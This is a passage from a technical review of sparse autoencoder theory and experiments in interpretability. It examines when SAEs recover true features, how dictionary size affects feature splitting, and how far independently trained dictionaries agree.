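Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when the SAE with the lowest loss has the true features as its latents. In their model, each feature is independently 0 with probability S and positive otherwise. The SAE has no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and it uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding:

x̂ = Wᵀ ReLU(Wx).

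They prove that W = Aᵀ, which makes the true atoms the learned ones, has the lowest loss in the limit if

S → 1 and aᵢ · aⱼ ≤ 0 for any two different atoms.

The first condition is extreme sparsity, meaning an activation almost never contains more than one feature. That feature's latent then has the right value. The other latents have inner products of zero or less with the activation, so ReLU sets them to 0.

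When features overlap, their strengths can come out wrong. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature now looks like the strongest. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. A better encoder would not help here, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation.

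In another of their examples, three atoms point 120 degrees apart and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder outputs latents of 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the features. This time, the encoder causes part of the error. The three atoms add up to zero, so no method could recover the original strengths, but a sparse solver would find strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which at least reproduce the activation.

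Cui and colleagues also claim that the true dictionary is the only solution under extreme sparsity when there are as many latents as features. This is false in general. Suppose the four true atoms are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating them all by 45 degrees still gives two perpendicular pairs of opposites, and an SAE with the rotated atoms reconstructs every point in the plane exactly. Since the loss has no sparsity penalty, both sets of atoms minimise it. The published proof covers only the case where A is the identity matrix.

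The assumptions are also far from real activations. The sparsity condition concerns how many features are active together, which can be large even when each feature is off 99% of the time. If each of the running example's 4,096 features is active independently with probability 40/4,096, the chance that an activation contains at most one is about 10⁻¹⁶. The condition on the atoms is just as restrictive, since at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less, which limits 768 dimensions to 1,536 features.

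For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted loss. If e is the error in the code, an SAE with the true atoms has a reconstruction error of ‖Ae‖², but the goal is to minimise ‖e‖². To bring the two closer, they weight each dimension of the reconstruction error, giving less weight to dimensions that many features share. In superposition this can only partly help, because many errors in the code do not affect the reconstruction, so no choice of weights can penalise them. On the language model Pythia-160M, reweighting raised an automated interpretability score in all 12 layers, by 3.8 points on average. This gain is useful but does not test recovery, because Pythia's true features are unknown.

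*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) proves a similar limit for data from two modalities, such as images and text. If a concept has a different direction in each modality, a wide enough SAE learns both directions as separate atoms.

### Recovery by controlling how often latents fire

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* allows several features to be active at once but restricts how often any two of them meet. It assumes that activations are exact sums of a bounded number of atoms, with nonnegative coefficients that are not too small on average, and that the cosines between atoms approach zero as the dictionary grows. The main condition is

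P(feature j is active, given that feature i is active) ≪ 1/√n for all i ≠ j.

For 4,096 features, 1/√n is 1/64, or about 1.6%. If 40 features chosen at random are active in each sample, any given feature is active in 0.95% of the samples where another is active, so even random data barely meet the condition. Related features in text would often violate it, and a parent feature is active every time its child is.

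Under these conditions, the researchers prove that the features are identifiable in a looser sense than usual. An alternative dictionary may have more atoms, but they must fall into groups, one for each true feature, and some positive combination of the atoms in each group must point in almost exactly the same direction as that feature. This definition allows feature splitting and does not fix the number of atoms in advance. The proof isolates each atom by combining activations. Roughly speaking, averaging the activations for all pictures with dogs isolates the dog atom, because it appears in every one of them and any other atom appears only rarely.

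Bias adaptation is a training method that replaces the sparsity penalty with a target for how often each latent fires. The algorithm lowers the bias of a latent that fires too often and raises the bias of one that almost never fires. Since some features are more common than others, the practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different targets. The default is ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

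The recovery theorem covers a simpler procedure. The atoms are random Gaussian vectors, all features are about equally common, and every latent has the same fixed offset b. The latents' outputs are also so small that they do not affect each other's training. Leaving out lower-order terms, the offset and the number of latents M must satisfy

½ ≤ b²/(2 log n) ≤ 1 and log M / log n ≥ 1 + b²/(2h² log n).

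Here h measures how large a feature's coefficient gets in codes of length 1. The lower limit of ½ rises if the coefficients are very uneven or if n exceeds d². Training then gives every feature a latent whose direction is almost exactly right within a bounded number of steps.

A latent with offset b fires on a fraction of roughly e^(−b²/2) of the activations, so the first condition keeps that fraction between 1/n and 1/√n. In the running example, the range is 0.02% to 1.6%, which includes the features' own rate of about 1%.

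The condition on M is far less realistic. If k features are active with equal strength, h² is 1/k and M must be at least n^(1 + k/2). That is about a million latents for 256 features with three active at a time, and about 10⁷⁶ for the running example. M must be this large because the latents train separately, so each feature needs a latent that happens to start close enough to its direction. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so the other latents can learn something else. Accordingly, 2,048 latents were enough to recover 256 features in the simulations when co-occurrence was low.

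The researchers also trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Group Bias Adaptation matched TopK in reconstruction error at the same sparsity and did better than an L1 penalty, though L1 gave more consistent latents across training runs in three of four comparisons. These experiments used the grouped algorithm with changing offsets, which the theorem does not cover.

### A loss with many solutions

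*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) analyses SAEs together with transcoders, which predict a network component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which encode several layers jointly. It also assumes independent features and S → 1, but allows separate encoder and decoder matrices and small positive cosine similarities between atoms.

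If each activation contains at most one feature, the SAE's reconstruction loss is zero exactly when

aⱼ = W_dec σ(W_enc aⱼ) for every atom aⱼ,

where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU. With the true atoms, the loss is close to zero if the cosines between them are small. But other dictionaries can satisfy the equation too, including the four atoms rotated by 45 degrees. Tang and colleagues show a trained example with four features, in which the loss is almost zero and none of the learned directions matches a true one.

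Training can also stop at a dictionary that does not have the lowest loss. For a fixed encoder, the loss is a convex function of the decoder, so every local minimum is a global minimum. For a fixed decoder, the loss is convex in the encoder as long as each feature keeps activating the same latents. Tang and colleagues call such a loss piecewise biconvex. It can still have points where changing the encoder or decoder alone cannot lower the loss, but changing both can.

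For example, take two perpendicular, equally common features and an SAE with two latents, one of which never fires. The other latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (½, ½), so it reconstructs each feature as (½, ½). Changing only this latent's encoder row or only its decoder column does not reduce the error.

Tang and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that a point like this exists for every assignment of features to latents in which each feature activates one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. If one of the two features counts twice as much in the loss, refitting the decoder and the encoder in turn doubles the latent's response to that feature relative to the other in every round, until the latent represents only that feature. The other feature stays unrepresented as long as the second latent is dead. This is consistent with Tang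 and colleagues' finding that restarting dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

The Linear Representation Bench tests recovery on artificial activations built from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active independently 1% of the time, so ten are active on average, and only about one activation in 2,000 has at most one active feature. The benchmark is therefore well outside the conditions the theorems cover. This makes its activations more like real ones, but they still have no related or nested features.

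A ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents recovered none of the features, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 85%. The ReLU SAE had 2,787 active latents on average, against 54 for the TopK SAE, so it was hardly sparse. In a separate test, a TopK SAE with 32 active latents recovered all 1,000 features.

Tang and colleagues also propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known directions. With 100 of the 1,000 true directions as anchors, TopK's recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6%. Improvements to the anchored features alone could have raised it to only about 86.4%, so anchoring seems to have helped a few others as well. For transcoders, recovery rose from 23.6% to 25.1%, a smaller gain than the anchored features alone could have produced.

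In a real model the true directions are unknown, so anchoring needs a substitute for them. For CLIP, a model that represents images and text, Tang and colleagues used the average activation of each image class, both as anchors and to measure recovery. With 30 anchors, the recovery score rose from 0% to 24%. This shows that the SAE learned directions close to the class averages, but those averages may not be CLIP's own features.

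### Why the results are compatible

| Result | Key condition | Conclusion | Closeness to real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | more features than dimensions, and features combine freely | a one-step encoder cannot give exact codes | fairly close, though real features do not combine freely |
| Cui and colleagues | at most one active feature, no positive cosines | the true dictionary has the lowest loss | very far |
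| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | any two features rarely meet | a simplified training method finds every direction | far, because related features often meet |
| Tang and colleagues | at most one active feature, small cosines | the true dictionary has almost no loss, but wrong ones can do as well | very far for the theorems, nearer for the benchmark |

An SAE can have the right atoms and still give inexact codes. The guarantee for bias adaptation covers only the directions, so it does not conflict with the amortisation gap. Earlier theorems that guarantee the correct support for most randomly drawn codes do not conflict with it either. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, those theorems assume that the encoder starts near the true dictionary, and they allow some codes to be wrong. Cui and colleagues obtain exact codes, but only when one feature is active at a time, a case the impossibility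 proof does not cover.

Restricting how often latents fire can remove the non-uniqueness that Tang and colleagues describe for reconstruction loss. Suppose the four features in the plane occur one at a time and equally often. Each true latent then fires on a quarter of the activations, but each rotated latent fires on half, because every feature activates two rotated latents. A target firing rate of 25%, or a TopK rule with one active latent, would exclude the rotated dictionary even though it reconstructs the data perfectly.

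## Dictionary size and whether features are atomic

Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem only compares dictionaries with the same number of atoms, and nobody knows the right number for a real network. The width of a layer doesn't determine it, because the bounds of Garg and colleagues allow exponentially many features per layer. Researchers therefore choose the size themselves, and the features they find depend on that choice. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a small SAE. In a larger one they found three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

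*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets finer. If the comparison holds, no dictionary size is the right one. Leask and colleagues conclude from their experiments that no single size gives a canonical set of features. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues replied that larger dictionaries mostly keep the common features found by smaller dictionaries and add rarer features, as expected if a fixed set of true features exists.

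### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. All had the same L1 penalty and between 35 and 44 active latents on average. The squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest.

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a latent from a larger SAE can be added to a smaller one, which Leask and colleagues call stitching. The reconstruction error falls if the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rises if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the output then includes it twice. Leask and colleagues added the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below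 0.7 mostly reduced the error, and the others mostly increased it.

Adding all 657 latents below the threshold to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs. One of these latents responds to "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error was also higher on these inputs, but only by half as much.

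The other 879 latents overlapped with existing ones, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for the similar ones. This almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some swaps were ordinary feature splitting, with two narrow latents replacing a broad one. In other cases, a latent in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if it combined them.

The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, although there the best threshold was 0.4.

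Stitching shows that small SAEs are incomplete. This is consistent with a fixed set of true features, because a dictionary with fewer atoms than features has to leave some out. The latents that seem to combine others are stronger evidence against the idea that SAEs find basic units.

### Splitting "Einstein"

Suppose each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A dictionary can have six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two per picture. It can also have nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and a sparsity penalty favours this dictionary because it uses only one atom per picture.

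If a large SAE merges features like this, its decoder directions should be sparse sums of simpler directions. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which takes the decoder directions of another SAE as its data. They used the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions. The direction of an "Einstein" latent split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

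To test these decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on an SAE latent's direction and asked it to pick that latent from five options. The model was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy barely dropped.

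Many latents in large SAEs are therefore not atomic. This doesn't settle whether GPT-2 itself has an atomic "Einstein" feature. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could come from a direction specific to Einstein. If GPT-2 had such a direction and always used it together with "scientist" and "German", absorption would add those two to the learned latent, where the meta-SAE would find them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

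Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent such mixtures by training the two SAEs together and penalising the main one when the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its directions. On GPT-2 large, average co-occurrence between latents fell by 7.5% and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9%. In one case, a single latent for "too" became two, for "too hot" and "me too". The gains were small, and the strongest penalty made co-occurrence worse. The penalty also pushes directions apart whether or not the network's own directions overlap, so a dictionary that is more "atomic" by this measure could match the network's directions less well. Levinson concedes that an "Einstein" latent may be a good use of a dictionary element anyway.

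### The sparsest exact dictionary

Peng and colleagues assume that true features exist and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then find. They consider dictionaries B with unit-length atoms and nonnegative k-sparse codes, and require that ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v, with the same fixed γ > 0 for every dictionary. They assume that one such dictionary reproduces each activation exactly using at most K of its M atoms.

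Their first theorem also needs richness. For every set of K atoms, the codes that use only those atoms must not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. Then:

- No exact dictionary of any size has a limit below K active atoms.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active atoms on some activation.
- An exact dictionary with M atoms and at most K active is the true one, up to order.

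In the running example, dropping even one of the 4,096 atoms would raise the limit on active atoms from 40 to at least 80. A further theorem, which holds for almost every true dictionary, gives a lower bound on the limit that grows with the number of atoms dropped. With a fifth fewer atoms, the limit would be at least 155.

For the first claim, richness implies that every K-dimensional subspace spanned by true atoms lies in the span of k atoms of the rival dictionary, so k is at least K. The proof of the second claim uses a graph that links each true atom to the rival atoms in its sparse code. Any K true atoms lie in the span of k rival atoms, so together they are linked to at most k. Any set of 2K or fewer true atoms is linearly independent, so it is linked to at least as many rival atoms as it contains. Peng and colleagues prove a new version of Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result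 about pairing. By this version, if k is below 2K, these two facts guarantee that each true atom can be paired with a different rival atom. The rival dictionary therefore has at least M atoms.

In the coloured-shapes example, if every colour and shape has strength 1, the pictures lie on nine rays, and the nine-atom dictionary meets all the theorem's conditions with K = 1. The six-atom dictionary is then the smaller alternative that needs twice as many active atoms, so "blue square" counts as an atom under the theorem. If colours and shapes vary in strength independently, the pictures fill whole planes, which no finite number of rays can cover, so the separate colours and shapes are the sparsest choice. Richness in the strict sense fails here because no picture is both red and blue, but Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition is enough to make the six-atom dictionary unique among dictionaries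 of its size. By this definition, whether "Einstein" is one atom or several depends on how the strengths of its parts vary, not on whether people can describe Einstein in simpler terms.

The richness condition is as unrealistic here as in the older theorems. No finite dataset strictly satisfies it when K is greater than 1, because finitely many codes always fit on finitely many lines.

The theorem also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries. One could add a "blue square" atom to the six separate ones and still reproduce every picture with two active atoms. In principle, the true size is the smallest one at which K-sparse codes reproduce the data exactly. Real activations never fit exactly, so a researcher can't find the true size by enlarging the dictionary until the error reaches zero.

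### Why common features should survive

An SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has features, and it only approximates the activations. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with this case. It replaces richness with a regularity condition on the training data:

- Exactly K atoms are active on every input.
- Whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is inactive with at least some fixed probability ρ.
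- For each support, the coefficients have a joint density on (0, 1)ᴷ that stays between two positive constants.

Now take a dictionary with m < M atoms and the same limit K, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common. If

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

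the dictionary contains an atom close to the true atom i, and the latent fires on almost the same inputs. A common enough feature should therefore appear in every dictionary from some size upwards, and in dictionaries trained on different data, as long as it is common in both.

The proof first shows that if the dictionary accurately reproduces the activations of one true support, then a single set of K learned atoms must span nearly the same subspace as that support. Without further conditions, many different learned supports could each cover a small patch of the subspace. But the condition on γ means that nearby activations have similar codes, so in some small region all codes use the same K atoms. The proof then recovers individual atoms by intersecting subspaces, as Hillar and Sommer's proof does.

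The theorem's guarantee is very weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms the theorem covers grows only with the square root of m, so an SAE four times as large has twice as many guaranteed atoms. The constant C doesn't depend on m or M, but following the proof with 32 active atoms gives a C above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so no practical SAE can meet the condition. In simulations with 4,096 atoms, eight of them active, in 512 dimensions, Peng and colleagues' trained SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. With the right sparsity and one typical frequency distribution, about 95% of latents had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger SAE.

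Nested features violate the regularity condition because a child is never active without its parent. The third theorem therefore assumes families of one parent and two children. A fixed number of families is active on each input, and each contributes its parent and exactly one child. Each child must have a reasonable chance of being the active one, different families must sometimes occur without each other, and strengths must vary as before. Under these assumptions, the SAE has one latent that fires with the parent and a separate latent for each child, for every family that is common enough, now compared with all families outside the ⌊m/3⌋ most common. The theorem establishes when these latents fire, but not their directions.

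Absorption doesn't interfere here because K counts the parent and child features separately, so the SAE has room for both and gains nothing by leaving one inactive. Merging them would also increase the error, since their strengths vary separately.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, here with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, mainly for finding related texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the small SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

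They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions were persistent. When they compared the latents' activity instead of their directions, the shares were 60% and 66%. Persistence was lower in the SAEs with 32,768 latents, at 48% and 39% of directions, even though these had only two larger SAEs to match. In these SAEs, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

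To compare training data, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Chance can't explain the SAE matches, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions practically never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be perpendicular and a small change in the data can rotate components of similar variance into each other.

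Peng and colleagues tested nested features using the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they picked the single latent that best identified it on one half of the data and scored that latent on the other half. Average scores were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, for both broad and narrow categories.

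Some parent features disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows the share of held-out words that activated the Gemini latent for an initial "a", grouped by the words' first two letters.

| SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents, 32 active | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents, 32 active | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 latents, 128 active | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

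At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead. Peng and colleagues call the directions of these latents "molecules". The "ab" direction, for example, was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction of the largest SAE plus 0.36 times that SAE's "a" direction. The largest SAE again had separate latents for "a" and "ab". It also contained more than 100,000 parent–child pairs, such as those linking "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", in which the broader latent usually fired whenever the narrower one did.

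### What the matches leave open

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Leask and colleagues measured how many latents of a larger SAE are missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues measured how many latents of a smaller SAE survive in larger ones, and both numbers can be high. They do disagree about whether the surviving latents are atomic, but a threshold of 0.7 isn't enough to determine that.

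A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If "pet" and "cat" are perpendicular, an atom halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a half-and-half mixture would count as a match for either feature. The molecules in the 2,048-latent SAE would also count as matches, as would the direction of its "a" latent. That direction consists almost entirely of the "a" direction from the largest SAE, even though the latent misses most words that start with "ab". Directions can therefore persist even when features split heavily. The comparison of activity is better evidence on this point, and its figures are somewhat lower but still substantial.

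Sparsity is harder to judge. The theorems assume that the SAE has the true limit K, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents, and the SAEs in the stitching experiments had at most 44 active. Having too few may have produced some of the composite latents that the meta-SAE found. In the Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between the directions for words starting with "a" fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, as expected if molecules were breaking up into atoms. However, the number of active latents also doubled, so dictionary size may not be the cause. A meta-SAE trained on the largest dictionaries would test this more directly, since it should explain very little if their latents are atoms.

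The controls give conflicting evidence about how many active latents the small SAEs need. When Peng and colleagues gave them 128, parent features were no longer temporarily lost, which suggests that the small SAEs had previously had too few. But persistence at 4,096 latents fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron, which suggests that 128 was too many. Perhaps a small dictionary needs fewer active latents because it lacks many of the features present in each text. The theorems, though, use the same K at every size and give no rule for adjusting it. Without an independent way to choose sparsity, it is too easy to attribute any split to the SAE being too small or too sparse.

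Shi and colleagues describe another problem with small dictionaries, called hedging, in which an SAE with fewer latents than features merges correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. The recovery theorem protects only atoms that are far more common than all the omitted atoms combined, so it doesn't rule out hedging among the rest.

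As Nelson and colleagues point out, it is also unclear whether trained dictionaries meet conditions like the one on γ. Many of them contain nearly opposite pairs of atoms, which would require a very small γ.

An embedding summarises a whole text, while interpretability researchers usually study the activations for single tokens inside a language model. Embedding models also learn to place related texts close together, which could make common topics unusually easy to recover. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next. Until someone runs both kinds of experiment on the same model, the differences between their results and those on GPT-2 could come from the model, the training objective or the number of active latents.

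### Why L1 can keep splitting

Dorrell's L1 minimum, which has one atom for every ray of data, is compatible with the recovery principle because the two results concern different objectives. Merging two active atoms into one lowers an L1 penalty, even when there is room for both. The recovery principle uses only the reconstruction error, with a limit of K active atoms, so using fewer than K does not in itself improve the objective.

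The theorems of Peng and colleagues also exclude dictionaries with an atom for every ray. Rich data contains infinitely many rays, so no finite dictionary with one active atom per input can reconstruct it exactly. Such a dictionary can reconstruct a finite dataset exactly, but as the number of rays grows, neighbouring atoms become nearly parallel. If two atoms are at an angle θ, γ² can be at most 1 − cos θ. With γ = ½, for example, no two atoms can have a cosine above 0.75, so only a limited number fit into any one subspace.

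The recovery principle covers only dictionaries with fewer than M atoms, so a TopK SAE with the right K might still split features after it has all M atoms. In a larger dictionary, spare latents could represent common combinations such as "blue square" without raising the error, and with noisy activations they might lower it slightly.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports one small experiment in which growth did stop. Its networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the network's width, the measured number of features levelled off under a moderate L1 penalty but kept rising when the penalty was at least ten times weaker. This fits Dorrell's analysis, in which a heavier penalty leaves more activations near the decoder's offset without any latent. But the count would also level off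 once every ray had its own atom, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the latents match the network's features.

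## Whether independently trained dictionaries agree

SAE training starts from random weights, so a researcher can train the same SAE again from another random start, called a seed, and compare the two dictionaries without knowing any true features. This test should be easier to pass than Peng and colleagues' comparisons across sizes and datasets, because both runs use the same data, size and objective.

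Agreement between dictionaries is necessary for recovering the true features but not sufficient, because every run may share the same bias, such as an L1 penalty's tendency to merge nested features.

### How to measure agreement

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They call a latent shared if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the absolute cosine similarity over all matched pairs of atoms.

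The two measures can differ widely for the same dictionaries. If half the atoms match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.6, the average is 0.8 but only 50% of the atoms pass the threshold. An average of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts recur and half are new, which is how Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) interpret it in *Archetypal SAE*, but it could also mean that every atom has turned by about 60 degrees.

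The similarity between dictionaries expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, an atom's best match in another random dictionary has an absolute cosine of only about 0.14. With 16 random atoms in eight dimensions, the average is about 0.6.

Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes that the two SAEs produce for the same activation. After pairing the atoms, they divide the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. If each SAE has 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.4 means that about 23 of them are active in both.

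### Why the estimates differ so much

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero with more runs. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in another run, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a complete list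 of what the model uses.

Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, reached an average cosine of about 0.80. The choice of measure explains only part of the difference, since 83% of the pairs in one comparison had a cosine above 0.58. The dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement falls as the number of latents grows. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one. The average cosine ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

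Song and colleagues also argue that Hillar and Sommer's theorem explains why TopK SAEs agree. TopK limits the number of active latents, and training reduces the reconstruction error. If the encoder also recovered the original code from every sparse combination of atoms, the dictionary would satisfy the spark condition. But a one-step encoder cannot do this in superposition, and the theorem requires far more activations than anyone could collect, so the case for TopK depends on the experiments.

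In one of those experiments, with 16 features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. An L1 SAE reached only 0.63, barely above chance at that size. In another experiment, a TopK SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features. The true features had close matches, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents differed. Low agreement between runs therefore does not always mean that the SAEs missed the true features. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine with the true features fell to 0.75 and the average between runs fell to 0.60.

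On real activations, studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than L1 on Pythia-160M, where the L1 SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its average. Paulo and Belrose found L1 more stable on GPT-2 small, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). In the latter study, with a little over 60 active latents, 81% of the L1 SAE's latents reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. But the L1 SAE was less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

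L1 may be more consistent because its penalty differs between dictionaries that are equally good under TopK. If two features are always active together, any pair of atoms that encloses the activations fits equally well under TopK, but the L1 penalty is lowest for the narrowest pair, which may not be the true one.

Agreement between runs also depends on the number of active latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs for each setting on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M. With 64 active latents, 64% of a run's latents recurred in both other runs. With 256, only 3% did. Dead latents explain part of the drop, but even among live latents only about 16% recurred. A combination of 256 atoms can reproduce much of almost any vector in 512 dimensions, so sparsity then does little to favour one dictionary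 over another.

### Features that recur and subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. About a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on 10 billion tokens instead of one billion still left about 8% unstable.

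The stable latents carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero, put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones, they removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable latents still damaged both reconstruction and prediction much less than removing the stable ones. Automated explanations of unstable latents tended to describe the spelling of words, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

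In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable latents, although many latents still received plausible explanations. Agreement between SAEs on the trained GPT-2 therefore seems to reflect something the model has learned.

The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run accounted well for the unstable atoms in another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often recover the same subspace but learn different atoms within it.

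They reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true atoms, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight atoms, all with strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general atoms almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane far better than chance. If negative coefficients are allowed, any two non-parallel atoms in the plane can reproduce every point in it, so the training objective does little to favour the true ones.

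The data still contained information about the individual atoms. About a third of the activations included exactly one atom from the plane, so subtracting the other seven atoms would leave only that one. Gerasimov and colleagues did this approximately, using activations with one active unstable latent, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's own directions were. However, retraining the encoder with these centres fixed in the dictionary did not improve reconstruction. Disagreement between SAEs can therefore come from the objective even when the atoms can be distinguished from the data.

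For GPT-2, the evidence for a shared subspace is weaker because the subspace is large. The unstable atoms effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable atoms. Even a random direction would have almost 60% of its squared length in a 450-dimensional subspace.

A stable latent could also be an arbitrary direction in a shared subspace that happens to pass the threshold. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-closest latent in the other run was near zero, so matched latents seem to be the same feature. But all the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably makes agreement look higher than it would with reshuffled data. The same is true of the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Paulo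 and Belrose.

### When dictionaries agree but codes do not

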